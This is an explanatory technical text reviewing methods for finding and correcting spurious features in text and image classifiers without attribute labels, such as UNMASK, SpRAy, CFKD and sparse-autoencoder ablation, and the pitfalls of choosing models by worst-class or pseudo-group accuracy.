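UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method for text classifiers, automates the whole sequence. Each candidate is a short piece of code that takes a text and returns true or false. For example, one rule checks whether the second sentence of a pair contains "no", "never" or another word from a fixed list. Because the rule can run on any text, UNMASK can use it to count examples, check an edit and form groups.

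On MultiNLI the search for rules went as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposed up to five surface patterns that should not matter to the task, which gave 625 rules in all.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each rule's code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 rules remained.
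3. A statistical test picked out rules associated with a label, with an adjustment for the large number of tests. A rule had to pass again on a held-out 30% of the pairs.
4. The program dropped any rule that held for more than 90% of a label's examples, since such a rule may be part of what the label means. It ranked the rest by strength, frequency and precision, removed near-duplicates and kept the top ten.

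The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with a label. It is the odds of seeing the pattern among examples with the label, divided by the odds among all other examples. Negation words appear in the second sentence of 31.6% of contradictions. Their odds ratio is 2.86, so they appear in about 13.9% of the other pairs.

### Testing reliance by editing the text

UNMASK first checks the model's ordinary predictions for signs that it relies on a pattern. If the pattern is associated with label k, the informative examples are the minority ones, which contain the pattern but have a different label. A model that relies on the pattern will wrongly predict k for these examples more often than it predicts k when the pattern is absent. All ten rules showed this difference on both BERT and RoBERTa.

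Texts that contain a pattern may also differ from other texts in further ways, so UNMASK then edits them. GPT-4o rewrites a text so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B classifies the edited text, without seeing the intended label, to confirm that the label has not changed. The result is the change in the model's probability for label k:

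Δp = p(k | edited text) − p(k | original text)

A rule counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. The table lists seven of the ten rules.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δp, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
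| More than half the words in common | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | confirmed | not confirmed |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | confirmed | not confirmed |
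| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | not confirmed | not confirmed |

The test confirmed nine rules on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in three training runs. The last row is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that a model need not rely on a strong correlation in the data. It is based on only 27 edited pairs, and with so few the test would detect an effect of the observed size about a third of the time. The average fall was also larger than for two of the rules that BERT failed on, so BERT may well use this pattern too. The three rules on which the models differ are better evidence, because the same edits that changed BERT's predictions barely changed RoBERTa's.

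A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits from MultiNLI and CivilComments and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. GPT-4o sometimes removes several patterns at once, so the change in probability is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. The rule's word list can also miss some forms of a pattern. In an example about Nepalese temples, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The list for negation contains "can't" but not "cannot", so the code recorded the negation as gone. A model that responds to negation in general would still respond to it in the edited sentence, and the test would understate the model's reliance on negation.

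### Using the rules as group labels

Each confirmed rule splits the training data into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present. UNMASK takes equal numbers of examples from these groups, pools them across rules and passes them to a correction method such as DFR. On CivilComments, the ten selected rules covered six of the eight identities that define the benchmark's groups, all except "male" and "female". The method did not use the identity labels.

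With these groups, DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 70.1% for DFR with hand-labelled groups, so the rules seem an adequate substitute for the labels. The comparison is loose, though, because the 70.1% comes from a different experiment.

Simpler ways of finding rules did worse. DFR with BERT reached 64.8% using the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, and the statistical filter raised that to 68.2%. GPT-4o's suggestions without the filter gave 65.1%. The ten words were all insults and included none of the identities.

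The same approach did badly on MultiNLI, where DFR lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 74.7% on this dataset with hand-labelled groups. The gap may be partly because they used held-out data, whereas UNMASK takes its balanced examples from the training data, which the network has already fitted.

A different correction, called a product of experts, worked better there. A small model predicts the label from the rules alone, and training combines its prediction with the main model's, so the main model gains little by learning the rules again, much as in logit adjustment. Ravuru and Srivastava tested a version that puts extra weight on rare combinations. They used HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that share many words, in which the second sentence follows from the first only half the time. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%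 and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. JTT, which uses the model's errors instead of named patterns, reached 58.2% with BERT and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 72.5%. Naming the attribute was worth the trouble in this comparison, and a full round of discovery and editing cost under $10 in language model fees.

### Reliance does not establish irrelevance

An editing test can show whether a model uses a pattern, but not whether the pattern is irrelevant to the task. UNMASK relies almost entirely on GPT-4o for the latter. GPT-4o proposes the rules, and no person reviews its list.

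One of the ten rules for CivilComments looks for derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest effect of any rule. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so balancing the data on this rule trains the classifier to treat them as no evidence of toxicity. Worst-group accuracy is a poor measure of any resulting damage, because the benchmark defines its groups by identity, not insults.

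UNMASK selected ten rules for each of two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. Most were lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty rules occurred often enough to test, and BERT failed on none of them. The average change in probability was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, since such words are what the task measures.

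The explanation is reasonable, but it exposes a limit of the test. An edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive must express the praise in other words, so a classifier that recognises praise in general should hardly react. The null result therefore shows only that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, not that it ignores them. By the same reasoning, removing insults from a comment that stays toxic should have had little effect. The fall of 66.8 points suggests either that BERT depended on specific insults or that the edits made the comments milder. The human reviewer found only one changed label among 50 edited comments, but checked only five edits per rule.

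Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery and filtering stages on RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. Developers use such data to test reward models, which score responses during the training of a language model. Some of the patterns were:

- In the safety questions, a phrase of refusal after a request for personal information went with the preferred response (odds ratio 161).
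- In the mathematics questions, so did the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" (22.7).
- In a subset called Focus, responses of more than 300 words tended to be the rejected ones (6.4).
- In a subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed the filter.

They tested no reward model, so these correlations in the data don't show that a model relies on them. Some are also more suspicious than others. Promising to solve a problem step by step doesn't make the solution right, but refusing to reveal personal information may be why people preferred the response.

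### Clustering explanation maps

It is hard to write a short rule that detects the scenery in a photograph. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) looks for candidate attributes by grouping images according to the evidence the model used:

1. For each image, compute how much each pixel or internal unit contributed to the model's output. The usual method starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer. The result is an explanation map h.
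2. Measure the similarity of every two maps as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and link each map to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use the resulting network of links to place the images in a space with few dimensions, and look for clusters.
4. Have a person inspect the images in each cluster and decide whether the model was using the right evidence. Cluster membership then serves as a pseudo-label for the attribute.

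Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy with little data and strong correlations. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation together, and the attribute agreed with the label in 98% of cases, which left ten images in each minority group. When the attribute was the brightness of a plain background, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect. It did much worse on portraits in which a watermark was usually faint on unsmiling faces and bold on smiling ones. It assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six of them (20%) belonged there. Those six were still most of the group's ten real members, and 20% is ten times the group's 2% share of unsmiling faces. When the label was blond hair and the attribute was gender, SpRAy produced no usable labels.

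Automatic clustering almost never gave good results, so they drew the clusters by hand after trying many layers and settings. They knew the attribute while doing this, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same labels.

Some of the failures would still have been useful to a developer who had no attribute in mind, because they revealed plausible ones. In a set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that happened to occur only in healthy samples. In the blond-hair portraits, it often grouped pictures by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for a different attribute.

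### Asking a teacher about edited images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) replaces the question "is this attribute irrelevant?" with one that needs only knowledge of the label:

1. Train an image generator on the same skewed data as the classifier.
2. Use it to alter each image slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
3. Ask a teacher, in practice a human expert, whether the correct label has really changed.
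4. If it has not, add the altered image to the training data with its original label. Discard the other altered images.
5. Train the classifier further on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a bird classifier relies on backgrounds. Turning the forest behind a landbird into a lake changes its prediction to "waterbird". The teacher still sees a landbird and doesn't have to name the background as the problem. The method then adds the edited picture to the training data as a landbird on water, so it can create minority examples even when the original data have none.

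CFKD requires many judgements. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. Recording a known attribute would take only 1,000 judgements, so CFKD makes most sense when nobody knows which attribute to record.

### Removing a direction from the model's features

With attribute labels, even imperfect ones, a developer can also change the model's internal features. Within one label, the difference between the features of images with and without the attribute gives a direction v, called a concept activation vector. Restricting the comparison to one label matters because otherwise the direction would also capture the core feature. If v has length 1, the method P-ClArC replaces the features h of every image by

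h − v · vᵀ(h − z)

where z is the average for images without the attribute. All images then have the same value along v, so the later layers can't use it. RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and trains the model further with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to changes along v. Both methods lose useful information if the direction of the attribute overlaps with that of the core feature.

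The next table gives group-balanced accuracy in the tests by Delzer and Bender. Where a cell has two figures, the method used true attribute labels for the first and SpRAy's labels for the second. "Both" means the attribute was skewed within both labels, and "one" means it was skewed within only one. In Camelyon17, the label is whether the tissue has cancer, and the attribute is a colour cast that differs between hospitals. In Follicles, which keeps its natural mix of groups, the label is the maturity of an ovarian follicle and the attribute is its size.

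| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both | 51.1% | 52.1 / 52.1% | 61.3 / 64.2% | 78.6 / 76.1% | 79.6 / 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, one | 68.1% | 73.9 / 68.8% | 77.1 / 76.8% | 85.2 / 76.2% | 92.4 / 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, both | 51.3% | 57.5 / 54.0% | 56.3 / 59.6% | 65.9 / 64.6% | 68.7 / 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Smiling, one | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
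| Blond, both | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond, one | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17, both | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, one | 75.4% | 81.8 / 77.5% | 81.0 / 77.0% | 81.5 / 76.5% | 75.1 / 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7 / 76.1% | 79.2 / 73.5% | 76.6 / 78.3% | 79.8 / 68.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the best result on six of the nine datasets without attribute labels. But its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it useful information that the other methods lacked. A person could easily be the teacher for smiles, but tissue samples would require a pathologist.

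CFKD's one clear failure, on Camelyon17 with one skewed label, points to the same difficulty. Group-balanced accuracy didn't change, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause because they lacked the expertise to judge the altered images.

DFR is probably better than these figures indicate, because it had to reuse training images that the classifier already got right. It also had very little data to learn from, with only eight images per group on every dataset but Follicles. The effect of wrong attribute labels is hard to isolate, since some scores rose when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones. A likely reason is that the validation data contained few minority images. On Follicles, though, RR-ClArC gained 7.3 points with the true labels and lost 3.7 with SpRAy's.

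### Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

A concept activation vector requires labels for the attribute. A sparse autoencoder can propose directions without them. It is a small network that rewrites the internal activations x of a language model as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here f lists how active each feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x and penalises total activity in f. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, so a person can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

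In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use such features to correct classifiers. They trace which features affect a model's output, and in their method, SHIFT, a person marks the ones irrelevant to the task. Switching those off improved the classifier's generalisation. Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) applies a similar idea by removing unwanted directions from the activations during training.

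Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, use a benchmark adapted from SHIFT. A classifier learns to predict, for example, a person's profession from data in which profession correlates with gender. The tester then sets the autoencoder features that represent gender to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. This accuracy depends on how cleanly the autoencoder has separated gender from profession. Brzozowski and Chung's training method, which ties each feature's encoder and decoder directions together, did better than standard training at every setting on the language model Pythia 160M. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, standard training did slightly better when few features were active at once and worse otherwise.

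They also point out that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn quite different features. The candidates a person judges therefore depend partly on chance.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features explain why classifiers fail on new data. They trained simple classifiers on autoencoder features and picked three tasks where these classifiers did badly on altered data, such as text translated into French. For each task, they took the eight features that differed most between the two labels. One language model described each feature, and another, OpenAI's o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance. The researchers then removed the least relevant features step by step.

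They measured the results by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Keeping only the top feature raised AUC on the new data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. They concluded that the third task needed all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC caused by the change in the data, so spurious features were not the main problem.

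A relevant feature can also fail when the data changes. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the most relevant feature, which responds to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. No judge should have marked this feature as irrelevant, and switching off other features could not have repaired it. The result comes from three tasks in which the language or subject matter changed, so it is weaker evidence about data in which only the correlation between the attribute and the label changes.

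Kantamneni and colleagues also found a real shortcut. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one feature separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often ended in a space. The researchers also found this shortcut with an ordinary linear classifier, by checking which words and symbols in a large text collection the classifier responded to most, so an autoencoder can help to name an attribute but may not be necessary.

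### When the judge is wrong

A judge can err by keeping a spurious feature, which leaves the classifier unchanged, or by removing a core one, which makes it worse. The damage from removing a core feature may not show in held-out accuracy. In the worked example with two features, removing the core feature by mistake would look better than correctly removing the attribute, because held-out accuracy would be 93.0% rather than 84.1%.

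A judge who sees only a feature's description can easily make mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who relied on that description would have switched off the most useful feature for the task. Before removing a feature, it is sensible to read examples that activate it or test how the predictions change without it.

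### Attributes without a name

UNMASK can find only what a line of code can detect, so it misses topic, style and most patterns of meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that when no rule passes the filter, as happened with the precise instructions in RewardBench2, the data may have no shortcut or may have one that the rules can't express.

An autoencoder's features don't fully reconstruct the activations, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* represents the remainder as an error term. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies this method to a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies, where some of the error terms affect the output. An error term has no description, so a person can't judge whether it is relevant, and switching it off may remove useful information along with the attribute.

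Some attributes, such as gender, have a name but no single visual form. Delzer and Bender suggest that a network has to infer gender from many smaller cues, such as beards, make-up, hairstyle and the shape of the chin, and this may be why SpRAy found no cluster for it. CFKD, whose teacher only had to recognise blond hair, raised accuracy by 11 points on one version of that dataset, where no other method gained more than 2.4.

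## Choosing and judging the corrected model without group labels

Most corrections have settings that the developer must choose. JTT needs a stopping time and a weight λ, MARLA needs a rank k, and nearly every method needs a learning rate. Developers usually train many versions and keep the one that does best on held-out data. If the held-out set is skewed, that version is often the one that relies most on the attribute. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

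Many methods described as label-free still use group labels in the validation set. Gourabathina and colleagues give the examples of JTT and AFR, which have a reputation for not needing group labels even though their developers used such labels to tune them and decide when to stop training. Tsirigotis and colleagues cite a comparison in which many recent methods of this kind became much less accurate without those labels.

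### What labelled tuning is worth

Two tables in the MARLA paper seem to show how much group labels contribute to tuning. When JTT is tuned with group labels, its worst-group accuracy is 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Without them, it drops by 15.5 points to 71.2% on Waterbirds and by 32.8 points to 48.3% on CelebA.

However, the higher figures come from the original JTT paper and the lower ones from reruns with different code. The lower ones are identical to results that Yang and colleagues had published in 2023. Their benchmark allows a fairer comparison because they ran JTT with the same code for three ways of choosing the settings.

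| Results from | Basis for choosing the settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | worst group in the validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | worst label in the validation set | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | worst group in the validation set | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | worst group in the test set | 72.0% | 70.0% |

On Waterbirds the group labels made no difference, so the 15-point gap must have other causes. One may be that Yang and colleagues tried only 16 random combinations of settings per method. On CelebA the labels added about 18 points, but the 66.0% has a standard deviation of 11.9 points over three runs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

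The pattern is similar for the other methods in the benchmark. Across the 17 methods trained without attribute labels, group labels in the validation set added an average of 0.1 points on Waterbirds and 5.7 on CelebA. Even a method that only shows the network both hair colours equally often improved from 74.1% to 82.2% on CelebA. MARLA depends less on labelled tuning, which added 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 2.2 on CelebA.

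For the last row of the table, Yang and colleagues chose settings by test results to find the best performance each method could reach. The row is an upper limit, because nobody can choose settings this way in a real project. Park and colleagues reuse several of these figures as baselines, including 62.6% for ERM on CelebA. The same benchmark gives 57.6% when settings are chosen on validation data. A reader comparing ERM scores across papers could easily mistake this difference for a difference in training.

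### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one label, which requires only the ordinary labels. Yang and colleagues compared 14 selection criteria as part of a benchmark of more than 10,000 trained models. They used each criterion to pick a stopping point for each model, then measured how far worst-group accuracy at that point fell below its value at the best stopping point.

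Averaged over 12 datasets, the shortfall was 2.4 points for worst-class accuracy and 10.2 points for average accuracy. The shortfall for worst-class accuracy was larger on CelebA (5.0 points) and on the chest X-rays of CXRMultisite (6.9 points), but only 0.8 points on Waterbirds.

It probably works on CelebA because the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer label. Training that makes the model better at recognising blond people tends to help with blond men too. On Waterbirds it benefits from the evenly split validation set, in which half the waterbirds are minority examples.

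A real validation set would usually be as skewed as the training set. The next table gives invented results for two models on 1,000 such images, with 95% of each bird type on its usual background. Model A relies heavily on the background, and model B relies on it much less.

| Group | Images | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 190 | 186 | 171 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 3 | 8 |
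| Landbird on land | 760 | 752 | 684 |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 24 | 34 |
| **Worst-class accuracy** | | **94.5%** | **89.5%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **30.0%** | **80.0%** |

A developer choosing by worst-class accuracy would pick model A, even though it gets seven of the ten waterbirds on land wrong. Those seven mistakes lower its accuracy on all waterbirds by only 3.5 points, and model B makes 15 more mistakes than model A on waterbirds on water.

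If each bird type were split evenly between the backgrounds, the same group accuracies would give a worst-class accuracy of 63.9% for model A and 85.0% for model B, and the developer would choose correctly. The choice becomes correct once about 14% of the waterbirds are on land. Worst-class accuracy is therefore least reliable when the correlation is strong in every label, which is also when correction matters most.

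Worst-class accuracy can mislead in another way when the scored groups don't depend on the label. On GRACE, a dataset of heart patient records, Gourabathina and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 67.2% for JTT and 52.7% for AFR when they chose settings by worst-class accuracy. When they tuned with group labels, the scores were 90.2% and 87.6%, and plain ERM scored 93.3%.

The groups here evidently combine patients who died with patients who survived, since ERM scored well on every group while missing nearly all the deaths. Choosing by worst-class accuracy favours models that predict more deaths, which usually raise more false alarms among the survivors who make up most of every group. A model chosen this way can therefore have a lower group score, but a hospital might well prefer it.

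### Putting a guess in place of the attribute

Other criteria replace the missing attribute with a guess. Tsirigotis and colleagues reuse the deliberately limited network that supplies the stand-in for their logit adjustment. Its prediction b takes the place of the attribute in the formula for group-balanced accuracy:

(1 / K²) · Σ Acc(y, b)

Here K is the number of labels, and Acc(y, b) is the corrected model's accuracy on validation examples that have label y and for which the limited network predicts b. If b always followed the background in the invented case, model A would score 72% and model B 86%, so the developer would choose model B.

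EVaLS, the method by Ghaznavi and colleagues that refits the last layer on high-loss and low-loss examples, instead uses the procedure from EIIL to divide the validation data into inferred environments. It then chooses the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment. If the reference model follows the background, one environment holds the 950 pictures whose background agrees with the label and the other holds the remaining 50. Model A gets 54% of those 50 right and model B gets 84%.

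Pseudo-labels also allow a stricter criterion, pseudo worst-group accuracy. The developer groups examples by their combination of label and pseudo-label, then takes the lowest group accuracy. If the pseudo-labels are perfect, this equals the true worst-group accuracy, which is 30% for model A and 80% for model B.

All three criteria assume that the first model follows the attribute. In the digit example, where shape and colour explain the same training data, a model that follows colour gets 85% of the validation pictures right and one that follows shape gets 75%. Each model's accuracy is the same for both labels, so choosing by worst-class accuracy always selects the colour model.

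Choosing by performance on the worst inferred environment always selects the shape model, as EIIL itself does. Each criterion is right only if the feature it selects happens to be the core one. A larger validation set from the same source can't show which feature is core, because Lin and colleagues' theorem applies to choosing a model as much as to training one.

When the assumption holds, the guesses can be very accurate. Park and colleagues report that environments inferred by EIIL agreed with the true groups for more than 95% of examples on coloured MNIST. This is a favourable case because colour is the stronger feature there.

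The choice of criterion may also explain part of the 27-point gap on CelebA between the original EVaLS result and the rerun by Gourabathina and colleagues. They say they chose settings by worst-class accuracy for comparisons without group labels, so the rerun seems to have left out the environment-based criterion. Other differences between the experiments may also matter.

Wrong labels cause a more serious problem. Suppose 5% of the labels in the invented validation set are wrong at random, and the pseudo-label is the background. The group recorded as "waterbird on land" then contains, on average, 9.5 real waterbirds and 38 mislabelled landbirds.

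A perfect bird classifier would agree with the recorded label for only 20% of that group, while a coin toss would score about 50% in every group. A developer using pseudo worst-group accuracy would therefore choose the coin toss. The two would tie at 50% if judged by accuracy in the worst inferred environment. The perfect classifier averages 74.7% over the four groups, so it still ranks first under the balanced criterion. The mean is safer than the minimum when some labels may be wrong.

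These criteria and the correction are also not independent when both use the same first model. If that model relies on backgrounds but not on a photographer's signature, its guesses will miss the signature in both training and validation. The corrected model could then rely on the signature and still score well.

### Choosing with very few minority examples

Even correct group labels are of little use if the groups are tiny. In the 2026 reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender, DFR usually refit the last layer on eight of the ten images in each minority group, which left about two for choosing a model. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

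A confidence interval shows how much a larger group would help. If a model gets a share p of n examples right, the Wilson interval for its true accuracy is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a model that gets 80% right:

| Group size | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

A result from ten examples could come from an almost useless model or an excellent one. With 100, the developer can rule out both, but still can't reliably tell a model with 78% accuracy from one with 83%. Estimating accuracy to within about five points takes roughly 250 examples. If waterbirds on land are as rare as in the Waterbirds training set, the developer would have to label about 21,000 randomly chosen pictures to find 250 of them.

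Comparing many models makes the uncertainty worse. Suppose 16 versions of a classifier each have a true accuracy of 80% on a group, and the validation set has ten pictures from that group. Each version has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one version had a perfect score would be 84%. Versions tested on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but the validation score of the best-scoring version will still usually be too high. The developer needs a separate test set to estimate that version's accuracy.

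Taking the minimum over groups tends to make measured worst-group accuracy lower than the true value. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and each group has ten test images, its measured worst-group accuracy will be 70% or less in 79% of cases. A low score on a small test set may therefore come from chance errors in one group.

Published standard deviations usually don't include this uncertainty. In the tables by Yang and colleagues, they describe how much the score varied across training runs with different random starting points. The test images stayed the same, so a small deviation doesn't mean that another sample from the worst group would give a similar score.

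### What a high worst-group accuracy can hide

Worst-group accuracy measures the share of examples in the worst-performing group that the model classifies correctly, but not how far a user can trust a given answer. To measure that, Yang and colleagues compute the precision for each label, which is the share of examples given that label that really have it, and report the lowest value. They also report the expected calibration error, which measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy.

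The next table compares ERM with DFR when both have the full benefit of attribute labels.

| Dataset | Method | Worst group | Average | Worst precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6% | 95.1% | 76.4% | 3.3% |
| CelebA | DFR | 90.4% | 91.9% | 63.2% | 8.9% |
| CheXpert | ERM | 50.2% | 86.9% | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| CheXpert | DFR | 71.7% | 78.2% | 27.6% | 39.5% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 12.9% |
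| Waterbirds | DFR | 91.0% | 92.3% | 77.5% | 7.1% |

On CelebA, DFR finds many more of the blond men, partly by predicting "blond" more often. More than a third of the people it labels blond are not. These errors are more worrying on CheXpert, where the rarer label is "no finding" and applies to roughly one patient in ten. About 72% of the patients the corrected model labels "no finding" do have a finding, compared with 62% for ERM. The corrected model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its prediction is right.

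The conflict between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision seems to depend on the dataset. Yang and colleagues call it fundamental, but in their Waterbirds results DFR improved every measure. This is probably because half the landbirds in that test set are on water. A model that relies on the background mistakes many of them for waterbirds, so removing that reliance also removes false "waterbird" answers. In CelebA, the main failure is not recognizing blond people as blond, and correcting it tends to add false "blond" answers.

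Precision also depends on how common each label is. If blond people were rarer where the model is used than in the test set, a larger share of its "blond" predictions would be wrong, even if its accuracy on each group stayed the same. A developer should recompute precision with the label frequencies expected in use, and decide beforehand which kind of mistake is worse.

### Questions to ask about a label-free method

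An account of a correction method should state what people labelled in both the training and validation sets. It should also mention help that doesn't look like labelling, such as a validation set with evenly split backgrounds, or a teacher network trained on balanced data, as in the tests of CFKD.

Knowing which network the developer started from also helps in judging the corrected model. Without attribute labels, Yang and colleagues got worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds from 26.5% to 82.7% with plain ERM, depending on the architecture and pretraining. The best network was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures with hashtags. It scored higher than the 74.3% that JTT reached with a more common starting network, so a comparison between methods is informative only if both start from the same network.

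A paper may withhold attribute labels from the training code but still use them to choose settings, by comparing dozens of runs on worst-group accuracy. The number of runs also matters, as does whether the baseline had an equally thorough search. It would be more convincing to fix all the settings on one dataset and report the results on another that played no part in choosing them.

A reader needs to know which groups the tester scored, how large the smallest one is, and whether the groups separate the labels. Those in GRACE apparently don't. It also helps to check the detailed results, not just the summary. For ERM on CXRMultisite, where the task is to detect pneumonia, the detailed results of Yang and colleagues list an average accuracy of 98.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. The model apparently never predicts pneumonia. Their overall table gives 50.1% for the same model, which is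 close to its group-balanced accuracy.

Yang and colleagues consider only one attribute per dataset, and they cite earlier work showing that a model corrected for one attribute can come to rely more on another. A bird classifier with 90% worst-group accuracy over land and water backgrounds might still depend on the camera, the season or the photographer's signature. The developer could test for all three at once using pictures taken by a new photographer in a different season, and would only have to label the birds.
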